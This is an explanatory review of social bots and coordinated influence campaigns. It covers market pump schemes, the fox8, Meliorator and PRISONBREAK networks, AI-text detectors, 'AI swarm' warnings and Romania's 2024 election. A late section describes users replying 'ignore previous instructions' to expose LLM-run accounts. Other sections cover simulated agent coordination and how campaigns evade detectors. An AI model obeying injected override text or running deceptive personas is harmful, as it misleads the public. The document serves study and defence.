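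The finding on prices changed between versions of the paper. Fan, Talavera and Tran (2018) analysed about 49 million tweets and found that bots had no significant influence on daily returns. Within the day, they found that bot tweets lowered prices, but the effect vanished within 30 minutes. The 2019 version and the abstract of the 2020 article report significant relations with both daily and intraday returns. The daily effect, which appeared after the sample grew, may be real but is probably small.

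As with the 2016 votes, the main difficulty is that bots and people may be reacting to the same events, since automated accounts post headlines and price alerts whenever a share moves. To reduce this problem, Fan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the tweets posted between the close of trading at 4:30 p.m. and the opening at 8 a.m. The links with volatility and trading volume remained, but most of the links with prices disappeared. News that breaks overnight could still prompt both the tweets and the next morning's trading.

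Many of the tweets also had nothing to do with investment. Bots that mentioned manufacturers, retailers and other non-financial companies mostly advertised products. In the paper's opening example, positive bot tweets about the publisher Pearson jumped from 18 to 4,349 on 1 May 2017. The paper reports that Pearson's shares rose by 1.01% that day, compared with 0.63% for the index. But the exchange was closed that day for a public holiday, so the price change probably belongs to 2 May. Beating the index by 0.4 percentage points in a day is also ordinary for a single company.

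Manipulation is hard to detect in the FTSE 100 because large companies' shares trade in such quantities that a promoter can barely affect the price. Any effect should be larger for the obscure stocks in the cashtag study, but the London sample does not include them. The cashtag study found probable manipulation but did not measure prices, so the two studies together are not evidence that piggybacking works.

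### Cryptocurrency pump-and-dump groups

Like penny stocks, small cryptocurrencies are thinly traded and have little supervision. Promoters openly organise pumps in groups on the messaging app Telegram, where they announce a coin and members rush to buy it.

Twitter bots seem to have helped recruit members to Telegram channels involved in cryptocurrency schemes. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Charting the Landscape of Online Cryptocurrency Manipulation*, collected more than 50 million messages from Twitter, Telegram and the chat platform Discord over three months. They sorted the messages by topic and identified 296 Telegram channels involved in pump-and-dump schemes and 432 in Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money. Together these made up about a fifth of the Telegram channels they studied.

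Nizzoli and colleagues then checked the Twitter accounts that had posted invitations to Telegram or Discord. More than 56% were bots or accounts that Twitter had suspended, and 93% of the links that bots shared led to Telegram pump-and-dump channels. The 93% is a share of links, so a few very active bots could account for most of it. Still, the finding makes it more believable that bots recruit buyers than that they move prices directly. A bot can help a scheme even if it persuades only one person in a thousand to join a group, because the group's members then do the buying.

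According to *The Doge of Wall Street* (2021), people do the first round of promotion after a pump starts. Within seconds, group members begin tweeting about the coin without mentioning the scheme, a practice known as shilling. A few minutes later, the most active members join the coin's own Telegram and Reddit communities and spread fake news there. Bots with many followers appear only after trading has risen abnormally, and they post about the surge. At about the same time, exchange websites add the coin to their lists of top gainers.

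These late bots need not belong to the organisers. A bot that announces every coin with a sudden rise will amplify a pump automatically, as a list of top gainers does. The price moved before these bots posted, which matters when measuring their influence.

Other researchers have found bots in the same market but have not established what effect the bots have. *Identifying and Analyzing Cryptocurrency Manipulations in Social Media* (2019) matched pump announcements on Telegram with coin prices and tweets, and found that most of the highly active Twitter accounts were bots. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) looked for accounts that repeatedly posted within the same half-hour periods. Some clusters of these accounts were probably running pumps, and their tweets claimed inside knowledge and hinted that a coin would rise. Others were spam or coordinated advertising. The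 researchers caution that it is hard to attribute a price change to a single cause such as tweets.

*Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity* (2026) compares sudden increases in mentions of a coin on Telegram with price and trading data. It aims to distinguish pumps from the many cases where people discuss a coin because its price has already moved for ordinary reasons.

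Traders also use the word "bot" for software that places orders, which is not a social bot because it posts nothing. The founder of Hydrogen Technology and a colleague hired a South African firm that ran such a program from October 2018 to April 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice says the program placed more than $300 million in "spoof" orders for the company's coin and made about $7 million in "wash" trades. Spoof orders are ones the trader intends to cancel, and in a wash trade the same party is both buyer and seller. Both made the coin look more heavily traded than it was, an aim similar to that of amplification on Twitter.

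### Regulators' cases in 2025 and 2026

Regulators now warn mostly about private messaging groups. The FBI's *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs* (2025) describes a scheme it calls "ramp-and-dump". Social media advertisements or messages invite people to join an investment club, which then moves to a messaging app. There the organisers promote a cheap stock that they secretly hold. The FBI says some of the supposed members "may be bots or fake accounts". According to *Social Media 'Investment Group' Imposter Scams Continue to Rise*, published by FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, complaints that mentioned ramp-and-dump fraud had risen by at least 300% compared with 2024.

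ASIC, Australia's markets regulator, describes the same method in *Pump and dump scammers intensify use of fake celebrity endorsements* (2026). Scammers use fake endorsements by well-known economists, including AI-generated videos, to draw people into WhatsApp groups, where other members, many of whom work for the scammers, boast about their profits. In one recent case a share price rose to almost $11 and soon fell to $1. The SEC warned in a February 2026 alert that the promoted companies may be listed on major American exchanges, so the targets are no longer only over-the-counter stocks like Cynk.

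Like a botnet, these groups show newcomers a false crowd of satisfied investors. But their paid members can answer questions and ask for screenshots of a purchase, which the simple reposting bots of 2017 could not do. Large language models could narrow this gap. In 2023, the fox8 botnet used one to write posts promoting cryptocurrency.

The cases that have reached court concern people rather than bots. In March 2025, American prosecutors indicted seven people over a scheme in which individuals in China allegedly posed as American investment advisers, and agents seized $214 million (Markoff, Tressel et al., 2025, *7 indicted in massive 'ramp-and-dump' investment fraud scheme*). In December 2025, an Australian court imprisoned four people who had used Telegram chats to push up share prices before selling. The following month the SEC sued a Californian fund, RB Capital Partners, and its owners,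 alleging that they promoted a penny stock on Twitter while secretly selling over a billion shares (InvestmentNews, 2026, *SEC accuses California fund of running $26 million pump-and-dump scheme*). The American allegations remain unproven until a court rules on them or the defendants admit them.

The absence of botnets from these cases is weak evidence that promoters don't use them. A fraud charge depends on lies and hidden ownership, so prosecutors have little reason to establish whether a person or a program sent each post. Regulators could find out because they can demand account records from platforms and trading records from brokers, which outside researchers don't have. In July 2026 the SEC created a Retail Fraud Working Group to generate cases from the agency's own data, and Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026) lists pump-and-dump schemes among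 the group's subjects.

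## Three networks that wrote with generative AI, 2023 to 2025

Operators of older botnets wrote their posts themselves or copied them. The Syrian bots of 2012 reposted a news feed, and many of the conspiracy tweets about COVID-19 in 2020 followed a template. Large language models can word each post differently, so investigators can no longer rely on repetition as a clue. Related programs can produce portraits, songs and video. Between 2023 and 2025, investigators described three networks that used such tools, one to promote cryptocurrency, one to spread the Russian government's views and one to call for revolt in Iran.

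### fox8: a botnet that posted ChatGPT's refusals

In early 2023, when ChatGPT refused requests that broke OpenAI's rules, its answers often contained the phrase "as an AI language model". A program that sends ChatGPT's answers straight to Twitter will post these refusals too, unless it filters them out. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) found bots by searching for the phrase, an idea they credit to two Twitter users. Both researchers had helped to build Botometer.

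The search covered October 2022 to late April 2023 and returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written and that the other 24 were probably bots. Some of these bots repeatedly linked to three websites, fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of the three, and Yang and Menczer named this group the fox8 botnet.

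The three websites posed as news outlets, but they named no editors and took all their articles from publishers such as Forbes and Vox. Their unknown owner had registered them within two days in February 2023. Pop-up messages urged visitors to install suspicious software. Only about 3% of the bots' tweets linked to these sites. The bots also amplified cryptocurrency hashtags and accounts, and most of their profiles mentioned cryptocurrency or blockchains.

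Individually, the accounts looked fairly human. Most were more than seven years old, and many posted selfies the operator had copied from Instagram or other sites. About a quarter of a typical bot's tweets were original posts, a little over a third were replies and the rest were reposts. The network as a whole looked much less natural. Each bot had about 14 followers within it, with little variation, whereas real users' follower counts differ enormously. A pair of fox8 bots was also about twelve times as likely to have exchanged replies as a pair of other accounts that had posted the phrase.

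The refusals give some idea of what the operator had asked for. Yang and Menczer sorted 1,205 of them and found that 81% came from requests for harmful, hateful or negative content. This does not mean that most of the botnet's tweets were hateful, because ChatGPT refuses hateful requests far more often than harmless ones. Another 12% came from tasks that ChatGPT could not do at the time, such as opening a tweet to reply to it. The operator was evidently using it to hold conversations as well as to write posts.

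This search finds only careless operators. The accounts averaged roughly one refusal each, so filtering out a few phrases would have hidden the whole botnet. The count of 1,140 also omits any account with the same operator that never posted the phrase. Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible, but the search cannot show how many careful operators there are.

The detection programs of the time did badly. Botometer classified almost every fox8 bot as human. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave nearly all of the bots' tweets a probability close to zero of being AI-written. OpenAI's detector did better when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets, separating 1,140 fox8 bots from 1,140 people fairly well in a test set.

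Yang and Menczer then applied the same threshold to 1,986 ordinary Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 (41%). They inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the flagged accounts had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector scored both "thank you" and "amen" above 60 out of 100. OpenAI later withdrew the detector because it was unreliable.

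### The Russian bot farm disrupted in July 2024

On 9 July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two domains and searched 968 accounts on X. It alleged that the accounts belonged to a bot farm organised by a deputy editor-in-chief of RT, the Russian state broadcaster formerly called Russia Today. According to affidavits supporting the search warrants, RT's leaders had wanted ways to reach people beyond television since at least 2022. The European Union banned Russian state media after Russia invaded Ukraine that year, and Facebook, Google and TikTok limited access to them (Central Florida Public Media, *U.S. says Russian bot farm used AI to impersonate Americans*, 2024).

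The developers began buying infrastructure in April 2022. Early the next year an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up what the Justice Department calls a private intelligence organisation, with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members included RT employees and had access to the bot farm. These allegations come from affidavits and have not been tested at trial. When reporters asked RT for comment, its press office replied that farming was "a beloved pastime for millions of Russians".

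The bot farm ran on software called Meliorator, which American, Canadian and Dutch agencies described in the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024). The software's control panel had one tab for "souls", the invented people, and another for "thoughts", the actions it carried out on their behalf, such as liking, reposting or commenting. An operator could choose a type of person and let the program fill in the location, politics and life story.

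The FBI and its partners distinguish three types of account:

- accounts with a photograph, a biography and stated political views, which did most of the posting;
- nearly blank accounts, which mainly liked other people's posts;
- accounts built from data that a web crawler had collected, which gathered followers and repeated disinformation from elsewhere.

The accounts posed as people of several nationalities and posted to or about the United States, Poland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Ukraine and Israel. Meliorator worked only on X, but its code contained references to Facebook and Instagram, which suggests the developers planned to expand.

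Because investigators had the control software, the evidence that these accounts were bots is stronger than in almost any study based on bot scores. The evidence about who ran them is also unusually direct. According to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, the case began with a tip from another US government agency that named two RT employees. X gave investigators the email addresses behind the accounts, which led to the two domains. A Google account connected with the domains led through a chain of recovery addresses to a phone number belonging to one of the two employees.

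The role of AI is less clear. The FBI says that the operators used AI to make profile photographs, and that Meliorator could choose a message's topic and framing to suit the persona. Some of the personas' other details came from Faker, a free programming library that generates made-up names and personal information. Programmers were using similar libraries long before ChatGPT. It is unclear which AI tools produced the posts, according to GZERO Media's *Old MacDonald had a Russian bot farm*. The posts that the Justice Department describes needed very little writing. In one, a supposed resident of Minneapolis shared a video of Vladimir Putin saying that parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania were "gifts" from Russian forces. In another, a supposed American replied to a candidate for federal office with a video of Putin justifying the war.

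Almost nothing is known about the bot farm's audience. Talking Points Memo reports that the account that posted the "gifts" video had 23 followers, and the affidavit gave no figures for the others. The Justice Department says that X had suspended a significant number of the accounts before the government acted. The government has published no evidence that any of the accounts were popular, though some may have been.

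### PRISONBREAK and the strike on Evin prison

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, beginning a twelve-day war. On 23 June, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Iranian authorities said 80 people died. During the bombing, accounts on X posted a video that appeared to show an explosion at the prison gate. Several international news organisations republished it, but BBC Persian later found that it was fake.

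Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University in South Carolina had noticed 37 similar accounts that interacted with the video. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) expanded the list to 53 in *We Say You Want a Revolution* and named the network PRISONBREAK. Most of the researchers work at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to human rights. They report that almost all the accounts were created in 2023 and lay dormant until January 2025. The accounts posted 99.5% of their output after that. About half had signed up with email addresses from the same unidentified domain. At least 30 profile pictures hid part or all of the face.

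Times below are for Tehran. Human Rights Watch put the strikes between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m.

| Time on 23 June | What the network posted |
|---|---|
| 11:52 a.m. | First mention of an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 p.m. | AI-made video of the strike on the gate |
| 12:09 and 12:33 p.m. | Claims to have heard the explosions |
| From 12:36 p.m. | Calls for people to go to the prison and free the inmates, with assurances that the area was safe |

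Few people saw the posts calling for the prisoners to be freed, except for one with a second, professionally edited video, which had 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. There is no sign that anyone went to the prison because of the posts. Iranian security forces took control of the prison that afternoon.

The prison video was part of a longer campaign. On the third day of the war, the accounts told Iranians to withdraw their savings and shared apparently AI-made footage of queues at cash machines. From 20 to 22 June they urged people to shout "Death to Khamenei", a slogan against Iran's supreme leader, from their balconies at 8 p.m. They posted nine videos of people supposedly doing so. Fittarelli and colleagues traced some of the network's footage to older posts by unrelated accounts. The operators had cropped this footage or given it a new soundtrack. The network also made fake BBC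 Persian reports. In August it shared an AI-made video in which three Iranian singers, all former political prisoners, appeared to perform a protest song with new words calling for revolution.

#### Whether the accounts were bots

Fittarelli and colleagues conclude with high confidence that the accounts worked together and used invented identities, but they do not show that software ran them. A program could keep office hours, but a team of office employees is a simpler explanation for much of the evidence. The accounts became busy at about 9:30 or 10:30 in the morning, Tehran time, slowed after 6:30 in the evening and posted little overnight. At least 75% of the posts came through X's website, although most people use the phone app.

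PRISONBREAK is therefore a clear case of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but probably not a botnet. Its operators may have been more like the Internet Research Agency's trolls, with better tools for making images. The accounts most likely to be bots are those that reposted the network's material and that Fittarelli and colleagues suspect of selling engagement. The researchers examined 83 accounts that had reposted a similar account, @TelAviv_Tehran, and suspected 70 of them of selling engagement. All 70 had also shared posts from PRISONBREAK.

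#### Who ran the network

Fittarelli and colleagues compared three possibilities for who ran PRISONBREAK and judged, without claiming certainty, that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, fitted the evidence best. They rated American involvement as having a medium-high likelihood and involvement by any other government as unlikely. Their first two ratings are close, so the attribution is much weaker than the one for Meliorator, for which investigators had account records.

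Their main argument is timing. The video appeared 13 minutes before the strikes ended and a minute before the first genuine footage they could find, which suggests that its makers had prepared it in advance. This is likely but not certain, because the video came 48 minutes after the first strike, and a team with the right software might have made a few seconds of footage in that time. Fittarelli and colleagues accept that a professional group could have done so, but consider it much less probable. The rest of the evidence is circumstantial. The network's working hours suit Israel's time zone, it promoted an openly pro-Israeli account, and Israel's foreign minister reposted the fake video.

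Israeli newspapers investigated similar operations at the same time. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Israeli papers and the Citizen Lab had found Israeli-funded campaigns in Persian that used fake personas and AI to promote Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah. These reports make Israeli responsibility for PRISONBREAK more plausible but do not prove it, because different operators could have been running separate Persian-language campaigns at once.

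### What AI changed and what it did not

| | fox8 | Russian bot farm | PRISONBREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts identified | 1,140 | 968 | 53 |
| Best-documented use of AI | Posts and replies | Profile photographs | Videos, images and a song |
| Automated? | Very probably | Yes | Not shown, and probably run by people |
| Operator | Unknown | RT employees and an FSB officer, according to affidavits | Probably the Israeli government or a contractor |
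| Known audience | Average of 74 followers | 23 followers for one account | Few views for most posts, 20,000 to 60,000 for some |

AI improved fluency most in fox8, whose bots could answer strangers in varied, natural English, which the Syrian bots never attempted. It changed personas less. Meliorator could invent a thousand people without stealing photographs, but fox8 still used stolen selfies, and most PRISONBREAK accounts used pictures that also appear on Pinterest, an image-sharing site. Generated images mattered most in Iran, where PRISONBREAK could show an event as it was happening.

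The cost of this material has fallen, but the saving is hard to measure from these cases. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments showing that small, freely available language models on ordinary computers reduce the time and cost of writing short political posts in character. It also cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, while readers in a survey experiment found the articles no less credible. Writing was only part of the expense, because an operator still needs real followers and accounts that platforms do not suspend.

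Generative AI did not bring these networks much of an audience. The average fox8 bot had 74 followers, about 14 of which were other fox8 bots. Some PRISONBREAK videos got 20,000 to 60,000 views, far more than the network's usual posts, but at least one had very few likes or replies for that many views. The network's operators had posted in large groups on X, including one with 17,600 members who promise to follow one another, and Fittarelli and colleagues suspect that the operators also paid for promotion. The number of Iranians who watched is unknown.

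The network's most successful post was the Evin prison video, which AI made convincing enough to fool some journalists for a while. It succeeded because news organisations passed it on to their viewers. The false report of explosions at the White House in 2013 spread in a similar way, through the audience of a trusted news agency.

*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a blog post by the American defence contractor Two Six Technologies, reports that more recent inauthentic pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages, compared with two in 2024, and posted more slowly. It also reports that most inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts attracted no real attention. A company blog is weak evidence, but the finding is consistent with the three cases.

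### Detecting AI-written posts

Recent tests suggest that detectors are much better at recognising an AI-run account than a single AI-written post. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users. The models received a description of each user, sometimes with examples of the user's earlier messages, and wrote a reply in the same discussion. The researchers trained new detectors on the resulting 263,594 pairs of human and AI-written messages in 17 languages.

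They then tested the detectors on the fox8 data, which was not used to train any of them. The results are AUC scores, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI-written item higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Test on fox8 data | Existing detectors | Best type of new detector |
|---|---|---|
| Single posts | 0.54 to 0.62 | 0.71 to 0.72 |
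| Whole accounts, scores averaged | 0.67 to 0.86 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

Averaging works because each post gives a little information. A slightly biased coin is much easier to identify from several hundred tosses than from one. With just 20 posts per account, one of the new detectors reached about 0.97.

Those scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that fox8 used an early version of ChatGPT and that its bots had already revealed themselves as bots. The human tweets in the test set also date from years before ChatGPT, so the two groups differ in period and subject as well as in authorship. A good AUC does not show how many people a detector will wrongly flag when AI-run accounts are rare, the situation in which OpenAI's detector failed. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that text from the larger of their two models was harder to detect, and they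 advise against automatic bans based on their detectors.

Another approach is to look for accounts that coordinate. Researchers seldom know for certain which accounts belong to a campaign, so *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) added invented channels, in groups of 5 to 20, to a collection of messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. The researchers posted nothing on Telegram. A language model wrote the invented channels' posts. Most were ordinary comments on the news, and the others promoted a fictional story, such as a rumour about a made-up relief group.

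Detectors that search for identical text found every campaign that copied its posts, but did no better than chance when a language model reworded each one. Detectors based on shared links or simultaneous posting were just as easy to defeat. A program that compared the meaning of posts did far better, separating the campaign channels almost perfectly when each published four campaign posts a day, even if half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

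The detector performed poorly on quieter campaigns. When each of ten channels published one campaign post a day, at most one of them was among the ten highest-scoring channels. In the hardest case, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign channels also flagged about 17% of the genuine ones. The detector wrongly flagged 27% of the genuine channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and other Arab ones, and none of the eight Israeli ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain that news aggregators and state-aligned outlets repeat the same sources, so their posts are alike. The groups are small, but a platform that used such a detector to catch quiet campaigns could easily remove one political side's genuine channels.

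### Users who prompt suspected bots

Some users test a suspicious account by replying with a new instruction. In a widely shared screenshot, an account with a Russian flag argues about the war in Ukraine until someone tells it to ignore its previous instructions and give a cupcake recipe, which it does. In *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) present such replies as a peaceful form of resistance to propaganda, because they expose the account in public without silencing anybody. They note that nobody has verified the screenshot.

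Like the discovery of fox8, the method depends on a program posting whatever its language model returns. A recipe is fairly good evidence of a bot, although a person could post one as a joke. Not getting a recipe is much weaker evidence that a person runs the account. Day and colleagues warn that a bot that doesn't follow the instruction may seem more credible as a result. The method would also have missed PRISONBREAK if employees were typing the replies, as seems likely.

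### The warning about AI swarms

In 2026 Daniel Thilo Schroeder and others warned of "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI agents that could run thousands of fake personas on social media with very little supervision. An agent is a language model that can plan and act as well as write. The agents would remember earlier conversations, join online communities, and adjust their arguments to whatever drew the most response. They could imitate a community with its own opinions, whereas older botnets mostly repeated slogans.

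That October, Schroeder and colleagues defined a swarm more strictly, as many agents with lasting identities that coordinate, divide up the work and adapt. Using AI to write posts is not enough, nor is managing invented people from a central control panel. None of the three networks meets this definition. The fox8 bots seem to have followed fixed rules and used ChatGPT only for text, Meliorator's operators chose what their personas did, and people probably ran PRISONBREAK.

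Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence that anyone was running fully autonomous swarms at scale, but they think the necessary parts, such as capable language models and methods for coordinating agents, are improving quickly and becoming easier to obtain. Their paper concerns Mali and Ethiopia, where they expect the harm to spread beyond people who are online. Journalists, politicians and religious leaders there use social media and pass on what they read, often by radio, to people who cannot see where it came from.

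The evidence that agents can coordinate comes from simulations. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) created a social network of 50 AI agents, ten of which were told to promote a candidate and a hashtag. These ten did not know who their allies were in one version, knew them in another, and in a third also met regularly to vote on tactics. Knowing their allies made them repost and support one another almost as much as voting did, although nobody had told them how to cooperate.

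The audience in that experiment also consisted of AI agents, so the result is not evidence that a swarm could persuade people. Simulated users may also agree too readily. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis built an artificial Telegram out of AI agents, its ordinary channels scored about 40 times higher than real ones for posting similar messages. Excessive agreement cannot explain why the ten agents cooperated more when they knew their allies, but it may make the simulation by Orlando and colleagues exaggerate how easily a hashtag would spread.

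Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people and AI to come before autonomous ones. People would supply local knowledge, credible accounts and judgement, and AI would translate messages, vary them and produce them in large numbers. PRISONBREAK seems to have been an early and fairly simple example, with a small staff that used AI mainly to make pictures and video.

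## Romania's annulled presidential vote of 2024

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. Polls had put him below 1% at the start of that month. On 6 December, the Constitutional Court annulled the election after intelligence agencies reported that a coordinated TikTok campaign had promoted him.

Romanian judges cancelled millions of votes using evidence that the agencies had gathered in days. Later studies cannot restore those votes, though they could correct the inflated bot counts that misled newspaper readers in most of the earlier cases.

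### From the first round to the annulment

On 28 November the agencies presented their findings to the Supreme Council of National Defence, chaired by President Klaus Iohannis. The Constitutional Court nevertheless confirmed the first-round results on 2 December after a recount, according to International IDEA's *Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024). Two days later Iohannis declassified the agencies' notes. The Court then reopened the question on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole electoral process, according to its *Press Release, 6 December 2024*. The run-off between Georgescu and Elena Lasconi was two days away, and Romanians abroad had already begun voting.

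The judges found that Georgescu had used opaque digital technologies and artificial intelligence in breach of election law, denying the other candidates equal opportunities, according to *Romania* (2024), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. They also objected to the lack of transparency in his funding. Election officials rejected Georgescu's candidacy in the 2025 rerun, which Nicușor Dan won.

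### What the intelligence service reported about TikTok

The fullest account of the TikTok campaign is the Romanian Intelligence Service's five-page *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). It describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active on 11 November, two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 were created in 2016 and had done almost nothing until then.

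Organisers coordinated supporters through a Telegram channel, where they supplied videos, hashtags and emojis and advised people on getting past TikTok's checks for copied material. The channel opened in June 2024 and had 1,088 subscribers on election day. It later reached 5,005, so most of them joined after Georgescu had won the first round.

TikTok gave the Romanian authorities its own data on 28 November, and the service included the figures in its note. They are much smaller than 25,000.

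| Source of the figure | Accounts | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | 25,000 | Network promoting Georgescu |
| Intelligence service | 797 | Members of that network dating from 2016 |
| TikTok | 1,183 | Used the hashtag #CG11 in every video |
| TikTok | 76 | Members of the #CG11 group that existed only to promote Georgescu |
| TikTok | 83 | Posted his name in comments with a particular string of emojis |

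TikTok linked most of the #CG11 accounts to real people who had volunteered their support. The 83 commenting accounts left 2,912 comments. Georgescu's official account posted 23% of them, and the others averaged about 27 each. These figures cover only two patterns of behaviour, not everything TikTok knew, but they point to a campaign of enthusiasts with a small number of suspicious accounts.

The service also described paid promotion by Romanian influencers, who found a commission on FameUp, a website that matches them with advertisers. A South African company, FA Agency, offered some of them €1,000 to share a video. Some influencers did not label their posts as advertising. Many posts looked neutral but carried hashtags that the service associated with Georgescu. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a study of researchers' access to platform data, describes one such campaign as promoting an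 unnamed ideal candidate.

Money also moved through TikTok gifts, which viewers buy and send to livestreamers, who can exchange them for cash. The intelligence service reported that Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian programmer, had given more than €1 million through TikTok. TikTok confirmed a smaller sum, $381,000, paid between 24 October and 24 November to users who promoted Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

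### What the documents did not establish

The evidence of automation is thin. The service found that the accounts did not share IP addresses, although it regarded shared infrastructure as typical of bots. According to VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, the service reasoned that the operators had given each account its own address to hide a botnet. That is possible, but 25,000 people using their own phones could also have separate addresses, so the finding does not show whether the accounts were automated.

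The 797 old accounts are more suspicious. Operators buy dormant accounts, as the Russian flood of 2011 showed, and hundreds of accounts becoming active on one day would be a strange coincidence. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion piece against the annulment, objects that the accounts predate the TikTok brand. The innocent explanation is that TikTok absorbed an older app, Musical.ly, in 2018 and took over its users' accounts. The bigger problem is that the note names some influencers but does not list the 25,000 accounts, so outsiders cannot check when they became active or whether software ran them.

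The note does not show that a foreign government controlled the network either. TikTok had told the authorities about accounts affiliated with Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, that targeted Romania and Moldova, but the intelligence service did not connect them to Georgescu's supporters. In a second note, the service alleged more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election infrastructure, probably with a foreign state's support. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) points out that the agencies did not provide concrete evidence. Proof of a Russian cyberattack would still not establish who ran the TikTok accounts. Brussels Signal goes too far in claiming that the documents contain no suggestion of foreign funding, because the South African company's offer to influencers suggests it. The note does not specify on whose behalf the company made the offer.

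Finally, the service asserted that the campaign had "managed to ensure his victory in the first round" without measuring how many voters saw the videos or changed their minds. Its evidence was the timing of Georgescu's rise in the polls:

| Polling dates, 2024 | Support for Georgescu |
|---|---|
| 30 October to 5 November | Below 1% |
| 15 to 20 November | 6.2% |
| 20 to 21 November | 10.6% |
| Election, 24 November | 22.94% |

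Georgescu's support rose steeply after 11 November, when the network supposedly became active. But a candidate who is becoming popular also attracts more posts, and polls may have missed some of his voters all along. DFRLab's independent analysis found that activity on Telegram and TikTok surged before his success, which supports the timing but not the claim that false accounts caused the rise.

### How false engagement could work on TikTok

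In the vaccine debate on Twitter, suspected bots reached few people partly because they had few followers. A small following matters less on TikTok, whose "For You" feed shows people videos from accounts they do not follow. The recommendation system chooses videos partly by how others have responded to them, so an account with no followers could help a video by liking or commenting on it.

Suppose a system shows each new video to 500 people, then to another 10,000 if it gets 50 likes. A video that 20 of the first viewers liked would stop there. If 30 false accounts also liked it, 10,000 more real people would see it. TikTok's actual system is far more complicated, and the company tries to discount false engagement, but a small network could in principle have a large effect. Counting accounts or their followers would not reveal this effect, and view counts, which operators can also inflate,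 would be inconclusive.

The same feature makes genuine popularity harder to distinguish from manipulation. If real users liked Georgescu's videos, the system would also have shown them to millions of strangers. The intelligence service complained that TikTok had classified his campaign posts as entertainment and so exempted them from its restrictions on political content, while heavily filtering his rivals' posts. That would have given him an advantage even without bots. TikTok could test these explanations by estimating how many people would have seen each video without the false likes and comments, but outside researchers lack the data.

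Outsiders can still find some coordinated accounts. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) reports a cluster of 68 accounts that posted identical political content at the same times, some of it with synthetic voices. Of these, 21 had names made of "user" and a long number, which is weaker evidence because TikTok, like Twitter, assigns such names automatically. If someone published the accounts in the Romanian case, identical posts and matching times would be better evidence than creation dates.

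### The networks TikTok removed

In a statement published in November by the Romanian technology site Playtech (2024), TikTok at first said it had found no evidence of a covert influence operation around the presidential election in the preceding weeks, nor of foreign influence. It said it had deleted more than 66,000 fake accounts, along with 10 million fake followers and 7 million fake likes, from September to November. It had also removed one network aimed at Romanians in September, but said this network had played no part in Georgescu's rise.

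TikTok's later disclosures undermined that denial. According to InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry site, TikTok reported removing six covert networks that targeted Romanians between September and December 2024. Their fake accounts supported several presidential candidates, most of all Georgescu. The largest network had more than 27,000 accounts, and TikTok removed it only in December, after the first round.

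TikTok's account removals are the best evidence that somebody manipulated the platform during the campaign, because the company could see private account data. They do not confirm every claim in the intelligence note. A removed network of 27,000 accounts is close in size to the service's figure of 25,000, but the accounts may not be the same. As with other platforms' takedowns, the total does not show how many of the accounts were bots. Support for several candidates could also mean that someone selling engagement had several customers.

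False accounts were active again in the rerun. Democracy Reporting International, based in Berlin, looked for accounts that impersonated candidates or parties and published its findings in *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy*. It collected full data on 248 accounts, of which 89 (36%) supported Georgescu, although he was no longer a candidate. TikTok removed 184 of the 205 accounts the organisation reported, so outside checks could find accounts that the company had missed.

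### Two years of investigations

The European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its election data on 5 December 2024 and opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 17 December (Albert 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*). It is examining whether TikTok did enough to protect its recommendation system from coordinated or automated manipulation, and how it handled paid political content (SCL, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*). The Commission drew on the declassified Romanian notes, so its decision to investigate does not independently confirm them.

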